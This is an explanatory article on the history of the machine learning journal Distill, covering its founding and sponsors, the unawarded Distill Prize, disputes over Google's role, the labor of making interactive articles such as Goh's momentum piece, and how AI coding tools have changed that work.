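# The Distill journal: its founding and sponsors, its 2021 hiatus, and the effect on circuits research

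## What Distill was and the problem it was set up to solve

Distill was a peer-reviewed online journal that ran from 2016 to 2021 and covered machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its articles were web pages, so they could include working code and diagrams that readers could adjust, for instance by moving a slider, to see how a result changed. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then both at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, founded it with support from people at OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. In 2020 it began publishing the first research on "circuits", which tries to read algorithms directly from the numbers inside a neural network.

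The journal's first issue is Volume 1, Issue 9, which dates it to September 2016, since the issue number always matches the month, according to Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians*. The journal launched publicly half a year later, on 20 March 2017. Kent Anderson thought the gap odd in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), a critical piece on the publishing-industry blog The Scholarly Kitchen. The editors explained in an August 2018 editorial that they had first run the journal informally for some months (Distill, 2018). On 2 July 2021 they announced a one-year pause and warned that it might become indefinite, which it did (Distill, 2021). Papers already under review could still appear, and the journal's list ends in September 2021, with 33 monthly issues over 61 months.

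### How machine learning research appeared in 2017

In most sciences, researchers build their careers on journal articles, but computer scientists rely more on conferences. They submit a paper by a deadline, and other researchers review it. Conferences typically accept between 10% and 30% of submissions, according to Sutton and Gong (2017). Rejected authors wait several months for the next deadline and try again, sometimes more than once. Researchers could avoid this wait by posting preprints, which are papers put online before any conference or journal has accepted them. In this field, they usually post them on a server named arXiv.

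Sutton and Gong matched papers from 63 selective conferences against arXiv's records. In 2017, 23% of the papers were on arXiv, up from 1% ten years before, and in machine learning more than 60% were. At ICML, one of the field's main conferences, authors had posted 204 of the 427 accepted papers before acceptance. The true figures are probably a little higher, since the method missed any paper whose title had changed.

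By the time Distill launched, machine learning researchers could share results without waiting for reviewers, but the standard format was still the PDF. A PDF cannot hold a diagram that recomputes when the reader drags a control. In *Distill*, the launch post on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) gave this as part of the reason interactive work had no research venue. The other part was that no existing conference or journal was dedicated to explanation.

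Good explanations existed, mostly on personal blogs. In a 2021 podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah said that his tutorial on LSTMs, a type of neural network, had drawn several million reads. But he also said that a blog post usually does nothing for its author's hiring or promotion, at least in academic jobs. Researchers who had built a visualization and wanted credit for it often had to write a conventional paper about it as well. Distill's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, calls this a "proxy paper". It made extra work for the author and gave the reader two things to look at.

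The founders based this claim on their own experience and offered no survey of hiring committees. Olah's career is partial evidence against it, since one university encouraged him to apply for a professorship even though he has no degree.

### Research debt

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), which the journal published two days after its launch, gives the fullest account of the problem. It compares a research field to a mountain. Every newcomer climbs it by learning the earlier work, then adds a few stones at the top, which makes the climb longer for the next person. Olah and Carter think much of the climb is avoidable, though researchers tend to take pride in it. They adapt the programming term "technical debt", which refers to the extra work that hastily written software causes later. Research debt is the effort readers must spend because researchers published ideas without explaining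 them well.

LessWrong's *Distillation and Pedagogy* reprints Olah and Carter's list of the forms of research debt. The first is poor exposition, when nobody has explained an important idea properly. Other ideas stay undigested because nobody has yet found the analogy or way of thinking that would make them easy. A third form is bad notation, such as the old convention that an object with extra electrons is negative, which every student has to get used to. They think experts suffer most from noise, the flood of papers that a researcher cannot filter or summarize without working through each one.

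The essay mainly argues that an author who skimps on explanation saves effort once, but leaves every reader to do extra work separately. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, so an edit that saves each of them one second saves about 28 hours in all.

Among researchers who all need to follow one another's work, the costs grow faster. Let *a* be the effort one researcher puts into explaining their own work, and *b* the effort it takes to understand one colleague's. In a field of *N* people, each person spends

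*a* + *b*(*N* − 1)

and the whole field spends *N* times that. The total cost of explaining therefore rises in proportion to *N*, while the total cost of understanding rises roughly with *N*². Suppose that *a* is 20 hours a year, *b* is 2 hours and the field has 100 members. Each of them spends 218 hours. If everyone doubles the time they put into explanation, and this halves the time it takes to read them, the figure drops to 139. Past some size nobody can keep up. People respond by specializing, and the field breaks into parts that no longer follow one another. Better explanation raises the size at which this happens.

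The model assumes that everyone needs to understand everyone, which is rarely true of a large field, and the essay contains no measurements of *a* or *b*. It does show why a choice that is sensible for an author can create a lot of work for everybody else.

Olah and Carter's remedy is "research distillation", and they want the "research distiller" to be a recognized role beside the theoretician, the experimentalist and the research engineer. They argue that refining an idea can take as much understanding as discovering it, so a field cannot hand the job to non-experts. One textbook author would also have too many ideas to cover. Gabriel Goh's Distill article on momentum, a technique for speeding up optimization, is a small example. Goh built an interactive diagram of the mathematics and, Distill reported, discovered while doing so that parts of the thinking behind it were incomplete.

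Olah and Carter believed that plenty of people wanted to distill research, but that almost nobody did because the work had too little support. A would-be distiller had no career path and nowhere to train, and colleagues did not regard the product as a real research contribution. Olah had benefited from informal support himself, but the essay describes such support as too unreliable to build a career on. Based on the researchers they knew, he and Carter rejected the idea that distillers were scarce mainly because researchers wanted their work to look difficult or disliked explaining it.

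### A journal as an adapter

Distill was meant to supply the missing recognition. The editors later described it as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing. In their theory of impact, a registered, peer-reviewed journal would accept work that would otherwise have been a blog post, so hiring and promotion committees could count it as a publication. Researchers could then justify the time such work takes, and more of them would do it.

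This reasoning assumes that institutions care enough about the venue to treat a web page differently once a journal has accepted it. It also assumes that authors were held back by lack of credit rather than, say, the labor of making an interactive article. By 2021 the editors no longer believed either assumption.

Much of Distill's administrative work came from its need to look like a journal. It obtained an ISSN, the serial number for a periodical, and registered with the Library of Congress. It also registered with CrossRef, through which publishers issue DOIs, the permanent identifiers for articles. Google Scholar indexed the articles, and in a launch post Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, expected this to help authors get academic credit. Each article went online as soon as its review ended, but the editors still sorted articles into volumes and issues so that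 libraries could handle them. Authors had to release their work under a Creative Commons Attribution license, which lets anyone reuse it if they credit the source. On its page for authors, Distill also ruled out work that had already appeared elsewhere in much the same form, because the editors worried that people would otherwise see a Distill article as the blog post accompanying some other paper.

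Anderson was rightly unimpressed by the ISSN, a clerical step that thousands of journals and magazines complete routinely. DOIs are more demanding for a publisher. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, a look back at the journal, Oderinwale (2025) points out that CrossRef requires fees, stable hosting and regular upkeep of records, which small projects struggle to provide. Registration made Distill papers citable and findable, but committees and other readers could still decide not to take them seriously.

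Carter and Olah announced the journal alongside prizes for outstanding work and a set of tools for building interactive articles. The prizes were open to work from any venue, according to OpenAI's launch post, *Distill* (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017), so people who never submitted to the journal could win. The tools were meant to reduce the labor of making interactive articles, while the journal and prizes offered credit.

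Distill was meant to publish original research as well as explanations of existing work. Nielsen wrote this on launch day, and he hoped that readers would one day use an article to alter a model, test a hypothesis and see the result at once, so that they could do research within the article itself. People sometimes remember the journal as only explanatory. Oderinwale, who also misdates the launch to 2018, writes that the goal was to clarify existing findings and not to introduce new ones. That description fits the articles available at launch, which covered such topics as t-SNE, a method for drawing complex data on a flat map, and a neural network that generates handwriting.

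### Readers and citations by 2018

By August 2018, seventeen months after its launch, Distill had drawn more than a million unique readers and 2.9 million views. Its 12 papers averaged 23 citations each in Google Scholar. The editors calculated that this average would put Distill in the top 2% of Journal Citation Reports, a standard index of academic journals, but they called the comparison somewhat unfair because it is easier for a journal that publishes very little to have mostly influential papers. One or two popular articles could also account for most of the roughly 276 citations.

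These numbers support the argument about research debt, in which an explanation is worth more when more people read it. They are much weaker evidence for the theory of impact, which concerned authors' careers. The editors also counted how many readers opened the notebooks attached to several recent articles, which let readers rerun and change the code in a browser. More than 6,000 people had opened one. That was only around 3% of those who viewed the articles, but it is a lot of people by the standards of an academic paper.

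### Interpretability, neurons, features and circuits

Among the researchers Distill served, Oderinwale singles out those in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it gives the outputs it does. This is difficult because nobody writes the network's program. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In the vision model that the circuits researchers studied, each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by numbers called weights and adds up the results. It passes on the total if that is positive and zero if not. Training sets the weights through many small automatic adjustments, and people can't tell what the finished weights mean just by looking at them.

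A feature is a property of the input that a neuron, or a combination of neurons, responds to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the article that opened Distill's series on circuits, describes neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them, studied as one small algorithm. In the vision model it examines, for instance, a neuron that detects cars draws on earlier features for wheels and windows. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its patch of the image and to wheels at the bottom. Someone who knows what the earlier features are can read that rule from the weights.

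Many neurons represent more than one feature. For example, one neuron in the same model responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A network can also spread one feature across several neurons that do other jobs too, so the definition of a feature has to allow for combinations of neurons.

The terms "circuit" and "feature" have both been used more loosely since 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines circuits as having nodes that can be whole components of a language model as well as features. The use of "feature" is less consistent. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several meanings, including a single neuron, a direction in the space of neuron outputs and a node in a circuit, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the level at which to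 study a network.

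## Who backed the journal, and with what

Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research all announced Distill on the same day in March 2017. They supported it mostly with people and publicity. The only sponsorship money on record went to a prize that was legally separate from the journal.

### What each organization gave

Google Brain's main contribution was the people who ran the journal. It employed both founding editors, Olah and Carter, whom Nielsen credited with the vision and the execution. It also employed Arvind Satyanarayan, a specialist in data visualization, when he joined them as an editor in 2018. Google announced Distill's launch on its research blog and, according to Anderson, owned the journal's web domain. None of the launch posts mentions a grant from Google or a budget. The editors said they did their Distill work on top of their research jobs, and nobody has published an account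 of how much of it, if any, they did on Google's time.

OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory, announced that Andrej Karpathy, one of its researchers, would sit on the journal's steering committee, and that Greg Brockman, one of its founders, would help fund the prize. Brockman and Karpathy wrote the announcement. Distill's prize page lists Brockman and Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, among the funders, but does not list OpenAI or Google. Brockman and Dean therefore most likely gave their own money.

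DeepMind contributed as an organization. *Distill*, the laboratory's launch post (Mohamed and King, 2017), describes it as a sponsor of the prize, and the prize page lists the laboratory itself. Shakir Mohamed, a researcher there, also joined the steering committee. Neither page gives the size of DeepMind's contribution, and the launch post does not mention money for the journal. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, so two of the four backers belonged to the same corporate group.

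YC Research was a nonprofit research group set up by the startup investor Y Combinator. Its contribution was the work of Michael Nielsen, a research fellow who served on the committee, wrote the group's launch post and later co-wrote a Distill article with Carter. The "considerable support" his post describes for the launch consists of the editors' experience and the committee, not money.

### The steering committee

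The committee had at least six members. Besides Karpathy, Mohamed and Nielsen, they included the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, whom Distill's editors thanked in their 2018 editorial. Packt's *Google Distill* (2017) also lists Mike Bostock, who created the visualization library D3, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at The New York Times. Bostock and Cox brought experience in making graphics for a large public to a committee that also had expertise in machine learning.

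Carter and Olah, the founders, wrote that the committee led Distill, while Nielsen, a committee member, wrote that it supported the two editors. Nielsen's account fits the committee's known activities better. When the editors had a conflict of interest over a submission, they went through committee members to find an outside researcher to handle it as acting editor. By August 2018 they needed acting editors so often that they wanted a way to find them without bothering the committee each time. Distill's page for authors also listed committee members as contacts for complaints about plagiarism or misconduct.

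The editors decided what to publish, and apparently they also made the decision to stop. Four people drafted the 2021 announcement, which appeared under the editorial team's name and does not mention the committee. Anderson called the committee an advisory board, which seems about right.

### The Distill Prize

Like the journal, the prize addressed the lack of credit for explanatory work, but it did so through a public award. Olah (2017) wrote about this lack of credit in a farewell post on his personal blog, where he had published his tutorials until then. Despite more than two million reads, he had worried that his explanatory work was less legitimate than research. An award would at least show that somebody valued such work, and he contributed $25,000 of his own money to the prize.

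The full $125,000 endowment came from five funders: Olah, Brockman, Dean, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. Open Philanthropy also gave $25,000. The other three gave the remaining $75,000, or $25,000 each if they split it equally, but no source lists their individual shares.

Distill expected each award to be $10,000, so the endowment could cover twelve. From 2018, the prize committee was to choose winners every year, with no fixed number, and aimed to decide by the end of February. Anyone could nominate work other than their own. Formally, the journal neither funded nor awarded the prize.

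Open Philanthropy filed its March 2017 grant for the Distill prize under potential risks from advanced AI. Its public record of the grant, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, lists two main expected benefits. Rewarding clear explanation might encourage a culture in which researchers understood their systems deeply, which could make undesirable side effects less likely. The prize would also help Open Philanthropy find and get to know researchers who thought and wrote clearly, and who might then be more willing to think about the risks of AI. Open Philanthropy listed better interpretability, which Distill later became known for, as a further benefit but not a major consideration in the decision.

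Open Philanthropy also ran the prize's logistics. It estimated that without its $25,000, there was a 60% chance that somebody would have administered the prize equally well, a 30% chance that the administration would have been worse, and a 10% chance that the prize would not have gone ahead. It nevertheless thought its administrative help would be valuable to Distill. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a grant with the same date and amount in *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*. Both records describe the same grant, so their amounts should not be added together.

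The prize's first round drew 59 submissions. Several were lecture series with many hours of material, which the organizers had not expected and had no good way to judge. In August 2018, nearly six months after the target date, the journal's editors admitted that they had not made an award. They partly blamed their own perfectionism and set a new target of Thanksgiving that year.

Their apology also shows that the legal separation meant little in practice, because the editors described evaluating the entries as their own job and took the blame for failing at it. Open Philanthropy could take over the logistics, but someone still had to watch the lectures, and that work seems to have fallen to people who were already struggling to keep up with the journal.

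No public record shows that anyone ever won a Distill prize. The prize page has no list of winners, and the journal's front page still advertises $10,000 prizes above the notice of its indefinite hiatus. The editors' 2021 account of why they were stopping does not mention the prize. Open Philanthropy's page, still online in 2025, describes the awards in the future tense. Both Distill and a winner would have had good reason to announce an award, since the prize was meant to bring public recognition, so probably nobody received one. What happened to the $125,000 is unknown.

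### Who paid for the editing

As far as the record shows, nobody was paid to work on Distill. The journal described its editorships as volunteer positions whose only compensation was the chance to help develop a new kind of scientific publishing, and the editors repeated in 2021 that it was volunteer-run. Open Philanthropy's grant page refers to "Distill staff", who checked the page before it went online, but this was probably a loose name for the editors.

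No operating budget for the journal has surfaced either. The editors never said who paid the CrossRef fees and web hosting bills, which were presumably small. The expensive part of Distill was skilled labor, above all the editors' hands-on help with other people's articles, and none of the announced sponsorship paid for that labor.

A prize could reward an author for finished work, and a well-known committee could persuade a researcher that the journal was serious, but neither gave the editors more time. The funders had given the $125,000 for prizes. It would not have funded a large staff, but it could have bought a fair amount of part-time editing or design help. No source suggests that the founders considered spending it that way.

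The arrangement also tied the journal to its editors' employers, because a volunteer who spends dozens of hours on somebody else's article needs a secure job and a tolerant manager. Google Brain provided the job, and perhaps the tolerance, so it subsidized Distill indirectly even if it never funded the journal directly. This makes it hard to tell from grants alone whose journal it was.

### Was it Google's journal?

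Anderson asked that question in June 2018, and his answer was close to yes. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organization, but he found no sign that it existed as one. The named publisher was the "Distill Working Group", and he found no taxpayer number or founding documents for it. A working group normally belongs to a larger organization, and he thought it was most likely Google. Google owned the domain, and all the editors worked at Google Brain. He emailed the editors and a member of the advisory board to ask about the journal's purpose, and nobody replied.

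Anderson objected to the lack of disclosure, not to companies publishing journals. When a reader commented that IBM and Bell Labs had long had their own, he agreed, but said that IBM put its name on its journal. He guessed that Google kept its name off Distill for legal reasons, because a company that admits to publishing may look like a media company and take on a publisher's liabilities. This part of his argument is weak, because he had no evidence that anyone at Google had thought about Distill in those terms, and a company that wanted to hide its connection would be unlikely to announce the journal on its own research blog, as Google did.

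His point about the missing legal entity is stronger and still holds, because neither the 2018 editorial nor the 2021 announcement states Distill's legal status. This can matter in practice. Another commenter on Anderson's piece was trying to help an author with a plagiarism claim against a technology company's journal, which seemed to have vanished without leaving contact information. Distill was better organized, with an ISSN, an address for ethics complaints and public reviews of its published articles. But its readers could not tell who was ultimately responsible for it, or who would decide what happened to the domain.

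Anderson also reported that of the 26 people who had written for Distill, 21 worked for Google and 12 were editors of the journal. The second figure cannot be right, because Distill did not have 12 editors. He attributed six articles to Olah, five to Carter and one to Satyanarayan, which shows that he had counted each appearance of a name on an article as a separate person.

The ten items that Anderson covered have 28 bylines in Distill's archive, two more than he found. The bylines belong to 15 people.

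| What is counted | Total | Involving an editor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bylines | 28 | 12 | 43% |
| People | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Articles | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Anderson's claim that nearly half of the authors were editors is therefore wrong, since only one in five was. But the count of articles is worse for Distill than anything in his piece. Seven of the first ten articles had at least one of the journal's editors as an author. The exceptions were the guide to t-SNE, Goh's article on momentum and one on a speech recognition technique. Satyanarayan became an editor two months after his article appeared, but this does not affect the total because Olah and Carter were also authors of it.

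The Google figure needs a similar correction. Anderson found five bylines from outside the company. If they belong to five different people, ten of the 15 authors worked for Google, or two thirds rather than the 81% implied by his count. That is still a lot for a journal that presented itself as independent.

### The replies

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, answered Anderson in a short post on his own site. He called The Scholarly Kitchen largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies, and he thought Anderson's advice to add a management layer and other publishers' habits was backwards. People already took Distill seriously, he wrote, so scholarly publishing should adapt to it. Anderson did have a professional interest in the matter, since he had run journals and publishing businesses for much of his career, but that doesn't make him wrong about who owned the domain.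 Downes defended Distill's quality, while Anderson's complaint was mostly about its ownership. Downes did not dispute Anderson's facts, and he even described Distill as a journal that Google publishes, which concedes the main point.

The founders wanted Distill to be a neutral venue, independent of its authors and their employers. In his farewell post, Olah argued that the owner of a personal blog gets too much of the credit for joint work, and that an organization's blog excludes outside collaborators and often plays down the individual authors. Distill listed authors and affiliations at the top of each article, as an ordinary paper does, and otherwise drew little attention to itself.

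Students and researchers at other companies could publish in Distill without appearing to be guests of Google, and readers could see where each author worked. But if Anderson was right about the domain, the site belonged to Google, which employed most of the journal's early authors. Some outsiders did see Distill as Google's. Two months after the launch, Packt used the name "Google Distill" in the headline of an article full of praise.

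The main safeguard for individual decisions was the acting-editor rule, which barred editors from reviewing their own papers and required someone without close ties to the authors to take over. The 2018 editorial, published two months after Anderson's piece, set out a more formal procedure for choosing acting editors but did not mention him. It attributed the conflicts of interest to the small number of people who both worked in machine learning and cared about this style of communication, and it proposed recruiting more editors. The rule addressed the risk that editors would approve their own work, but it could not change who owned the journal or how its list of authors looked to outsiders.

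Leaving out two notices from the editors, the archive shows 20 items after the ten that Anderson counted. Olah or Carter is an author of six of them, or 30%, down from 70%, although this counts the Circuits thread, a collection of nine short articles, as a single item. The journal also carried on after both founders left Google Brain, which a true house journal would have been unlikely to do.

The criticism still affected what Distill published. In 2021 the editors wrote that people sometimes cited articles by editors as a sign of corruption, and that they had held back several of their own that they thought readers would have valued. They considered articles by editors one of the good things about Distill, since few other people had the skills or enthusiasm to make them.

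## How an article was made and how many hours it took

Making a Distill article was more like building a small website than writing a paper. Authors wrote the text in HTML, the language of web pages, and programmed the interactive diagrams in JavaScript. Most researchers lacked some of the necessary skills, especially in design, so the editors did much of the work of improving articles themselves.

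### The template and the repository

The text was the easy part of making a Distill article. *How to Create a Distill Article*, the journal's guide for authors, starts with a complete article only a few lines long, a single HTML file that loads one script from the journal's site. When a browser opened the file, the script applied Distill's layout and typography. Authors marked citations and footnotes with special tags and supplied their references in a standard format. The script numbered the citations, built the bibliography, and showed the details of a reference when the reader's cursor passed over its number. Authors could preview the result on a laptop without running a web server.

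The template did much less for diagrams. The guide recommended Mike Bostock's library D3 for dynamic ones. D3 helps with drawing, but the author still has to program what a diagram calculates and how it responds. Distill later released a starter kit with the tools used to make *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, one of its more ambitious articles. The kit came with little documentation, but authors could ask for help in the journal's chat group.

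Each article had its own repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and track changes. To submit, an author shared the repository with Distill's reviewing account and emailed the editors. Distill's server then built the page and put it at an unlisted address, behind a password that the author could set. Authors could send the address to colleagues for early comments. The server rebuilt the page after every change if the repository belonged to an organization that had given Distill administrator access. If the repository was on a personal account, the server tried to rebuild the page once a day.

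Reviewers and editors left their comments in the same repository, which became public when the article came out. Distill's editors pointed out in 2018 that readers can follow Gabriel Goh's article on momentum from its early drafts through review to later corrections.

### What Goh's diagrams show

*Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) is about a common method for training neural networks. Training is a search for weights *w* that make some measure of error, *f*(*w*), as small as possible. The simplest method is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step in the direction in which the error falls fastest:

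*w*ₖ₊₁ = *w*ₖ − α∇*f*(*w*ₖ)

Here ∇*f* is the slope of the error and α is the step size. Progress often starts well and then slows to a crawl, because the error can be steep in one direction and almost flat in another. Momentum adds a memory of earlier slopes, *z*, and a number β that controls how slowly the memory fades:

*z*ₖ₊₁ = β*z*ₖ + ∇*f*(*w*ₖ)

*w*ₖ₊₁ = *w*ₖ − α*z*ₖ₊₁

With β = 0, momentum becomes gradient descent again. People usually explain momentum as a heavy ball rolling down a hill. Goh thought this explanation was correct but left much of the method's behavior unexplained.

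The diagram at the top of the article is a contour map of an error surface, with sliders for α and β. Moving either slider redraws the path the method takes from a fixed starting point. At some settings the method moves slowly along a valley, and at others it overshoots and swings back and forth.

To explain why, Goh turns to a simpler, bowl-shaped surface, on which the error splits into independent parts. Each part has its own curvature λ, known as an eigenvalue. Every step of gradient descent multiplies the part with curvature λ by 1 − αλ. One interactive diagram shows three such parts, with curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and how much each contributes to the remaining error as the reader changes the step size. A later one does the same with momentum. Goh's formulas give these factors, ignoring plus and minus signs, for four settings:

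| Setting | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, α = 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Gradient descent, α = 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Gradient descent, α = 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Momentum, α = 3.31, β = 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

When the factor is close to 1, the error shrinks slowly, and above 1 it grows. At α = 1, the error in the steepest part disappears in a single step, while the error in the flattest part hardly changes. A larger step helps the flattest part only slightly, and beyond α = 2 the error in the steepest part grows. The best step size for gradient descent is 1.98. Momentum makes a much larger step safe, and the error then shrinks at the same rate in all three parts. In the long run, gradient descent at its best step size needs about 230 steps to cut the error a hundredfold, while momentum needs about 23.

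The last row probably also explains the gap Goh found in his own thinking while building the diagram. Distill's editors traced this gap to the surprising ways momentum flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues. They did not go into the mathematics, but Goh's formulas imply that, over a range of settings, every part of the error shrinks by a factor of √β per step, whatever its curvature. Goh calls this surprising in a footnote, which incorrectly gives the factor as 2√β.

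It makes sense that programming the diagram revealed this. A diagram with sliders has to be right at every setting, including those its author has never thought about, while someone drawing a static figure can choose settings they already understand.

### What a static figure would lose

The static table above conveys the main result because somebody had already picked four settings worth looking at. A PDF would need 100 panels to cover ten positions on each of two sliders, and a reader would still struggle to see the exact point at which a path stops settling down.

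*Crossing the Chasm* (2026), a paper on the design of visual aids, describes what a slider adds to a similar article about an algorithm. Readers silently predict what the algorithm will do, move the slider to test the prediction, and revise their assumptions if the simulation does something else. Readers also make predictions about printed figures, but can check them only against the cases the author chose to print. This is a plausible account of how a slider might help, but the paper's analysis of the example doesn't measure whether it did.

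Some readers edit an article's code as well as moving its sliders. In *Why Momentum Works (2017)* (2025), a discussion on the programming forum Hacker News, one reader had changed the code behind Goh's opening diagram, which runs for a fixed 150 steps. This reader tried to make momentum settle near the lowest point within 50 steps and found it difficult, while two methods from a standard software library got there after calculating the slope 34 and 43 times. Another reader objected that those methods do not work on real neural networks. Readers were still using the article's code to argue about its subject eight years after publication, roughly as the founders had hoped.

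### The help Goh had

Goh is the article's only named author, but in the acknowledgments he credits several other people with helping. Carter redesigned many of the interactive figures, gave all of them a consistent look and made the page run faster. Olah commented on everything from the structure of the argument to the alignment of the equations, and Nielsen came up with the title. One of the two reviewers found two errors that Goh calls non-trivial. After publication, one reader found another mistake in an equation, and a second corrected typos and grammar throughout.

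Olah remembered the division of labor a little differently in 2025, in comments that appear in a fuller copy of the Hacker News discussion on the site frontpage. He called Goh's article a best case among those the editors had not written themselves, and he did not recall the editors writing any code for it. Goh's account of what Carter did is probably more accurate, because Goh wrote it at the time and it is hard to speed up a web page without changing its code. The two agree that the editors spent many tens of hours giving feedback on the text and diagrams, even though Olah considered Goh a phenomenal author.

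### Hours per article

Distill's submission page warned authors that writing and illustrating an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours. That figure covered the work of authors and their collaborators but not the editors' time.

In August 2018 Distill's editors wrote that the mentoring they had been attempting could take 20 to 80 hours per article. In 2021 the team recalled spending more than 50 hours on some of the early articles, helping with diagrams, writing style and presentation, and compared this to the work of writing a short article of their own. By then they had generally cut back on this help.

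In the 2025 discussion, the writer Gwern said that Distill articles took hundreds of hours of highly skilled work. Olah thought 50 to 200 hours was a pretty good range. He did not say whether this included the editors' time, so his estimate can't simply be added to the other figures or used to check them.

If each of the 12 papers published by August 2018 had needed 20 to 80 hours of mentoring, the editors would have spent 240 to 960 hours on them, or 6 to 24 full working weeks.

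The figure of 960 hours is an upper bound, and the real total for those papers was probably much lower. The editors said that mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours, not that it took that long on average. They also co-wrote seven of the first ten articles, and their work on those was mostly writing, which the estimate doesn't cover. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out submissions that Distill never published. The editors said that they had often volunteered tens of hours per submitted article, so their mentoring as a whole may have taken more time than the published papers suggest.

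Even the lower figure is six weeks of full-time work for a handful of volunteers. In 2018 the editors said they were overworked and found it hard to mentor authors whose papers they also had to accept or reject. By 2021 they thought the main thing holding authors back was the effort and rare skills that an article required.

### An author's account

Sam Greydanus published a Distill article on value learning, in which a program learns to predict the rewards its actions will bring. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a post on his own site, he advised future authors to allow about twice as long as for a conference paper, both to get from the first idea to a final draft and for the review.

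Much of the extra time went into working out what to say. He reread a standard textbook, watched a course of lectures, and spent a lot of time at a whiteboard. A couple of times he deleted the whole draft and started again. He drew his diagrams in Illustrator, a drawing program, and coded his demonstrations in JavaScript. For Distill he also had to picture explaining his results to a smart undergraduate, instead of the professor he imagined when writing a conference paper.

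Greydanus found the process frustrating and at times painful, but he recommended it and thought it would make people better researchers. He praised the editors for the time they spent teaching him. He was sympathetic to the journal, though, and later helped draft the announcement of its hiatus. His estimate also shows how much work Distill required of its authors. In the time it took to write one Distill article, which counted as one publication at best, a researcher could have written about two conference papers.

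### Notebooks and evidence on learning

Distill's editors wanted readers to move gradually from reading an article to doing their own research. That step is normally large, because a reader has to install software and reconstruct what the authors did. Several articles therefore came with notebooks containing the code behind important diagrams, and a reader could sometimes have a new experiment running within minutes. Distill called this "active reproducibility", meaning that it made results convenient to reproduce, not just possible to reproduce.

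More than 6,000 readers, about 3% of the audience, opened a notebook, but nobody reported how many of them ran the code or changed anything. The figure shows interest, but it can't show whether people understood the articles better.

Controlled studies of interactive explanations have had mixed results. *exploRNN* (2020), the closest to Distill in subject, compared an interactive environment for learning about recurrent neural networks, which process sequences such as text, with a written version of the same content. The researchers found no significant difference in comprehension or in transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to new problems. People who read the text recalled it better, even though they found the material harder. The researchers suggest that these readers may have made more effort to compensate, or were more used to learning from text. They also saw a possible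 first sign that interactive environments lead to deeper understanding, though the results only weakly support this.

*Explorable Proofs* (2026) reports a more favorable result for mathematical proofs that readers can explore by trying out examples. Participants who used them answered comprehension questions more correctly and in more detail than a comparison group who could put questions to a chatbot. They tried 10.8 examples on average, while the comparison group asked 2.8 questions. An instructor also preferred the explorable group's descriptions of the proofs more often. The researchers think the speed of switching between examples was an important factor, although they mention the novelty of the interface too. Since the comparison group had a chatbot, the study doesn't measure how much better an interactive page is than the same page with static figures.

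Neither study tested a Distill article. In his 2021 thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, Conlen described a lack of evidence about how people use interactive articles in real situations, and connected it to the lack of good design advice for authors. The case for interactivity seems strongest where a reader benefits from trying many examples quickly, as with Goh's sliders. The case for making it a general rule is much weaker, and Distill never did so. Its submission page said that articles would often, but not always, use interactive media, and Greydanus pointed out that some strong ones had no demonstrations.

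### What AI coding tools have changed

When Distill was publishing, people had to write the code for every interactive diagram by hand. Language models can now do much of this. In December 2025, the programmer Simon Willison reported that he had built more than 150 small web tools in two years, almost all with code written by language models (Willison, 2025). Each is a single file of HTML and JavaScript, much like a simple Distill article, though most people would use them for practical tasks rather than to learn a difficult idea.

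Models can also produce whole explanations. In *Evaluating Interactivity*, Wang, Wang and Wen (2026) collected 2,497 AI-generated interactive explanations of 127 computer science concepts and studied how to tell which were good. They described each page as a set of states that a learner can reach and the actions that lead from one to another, then compared it with an ideal version for the same concept. On a balanced sample, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of interactivity. On a second sample, which they labeled as biased, the correlation was only 0.21 and not statistically significant.

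Automatic tests of whether the code worked did worse. Their results correlated negatively with the human ratings on the balanced sample, so passing the tests did not indicate that a page was good to learn from. Wang and colleagues used six models, several of them small or old by 2026. Current models would presumably produce better pages, but people would still need a standard for judging them. In this study, experts had to define good interaction before a model could help extend the ideal versions to more concepts.

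None of these sources measures how many hours an article of Distill's quality would take today. *LLM literacy series · companion*, an account from the University of New Mexico of making seven explainers with Anthropic's model Claude, comes close to recording the work. But its authors did not remember their hours well enough to report them, so they estimated how much of each conversation's capacity they had used. They also did a separate round of work at the end, because the explainers had different designs and did not feel like a series.

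In the frontpage copy of the 2025 discussion, Olah thought AI assistants could help quite a bit with implementing interactive diagrams, especially for authors with no background in web development. Implementation had taken a significant fraction of the total time. Gwern was more doubtful about letting models work alone, because the models of spring 2025 were bad at interpreting screenshots and diagrams and so could not check their own results. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so this objection is probably much weaker now.

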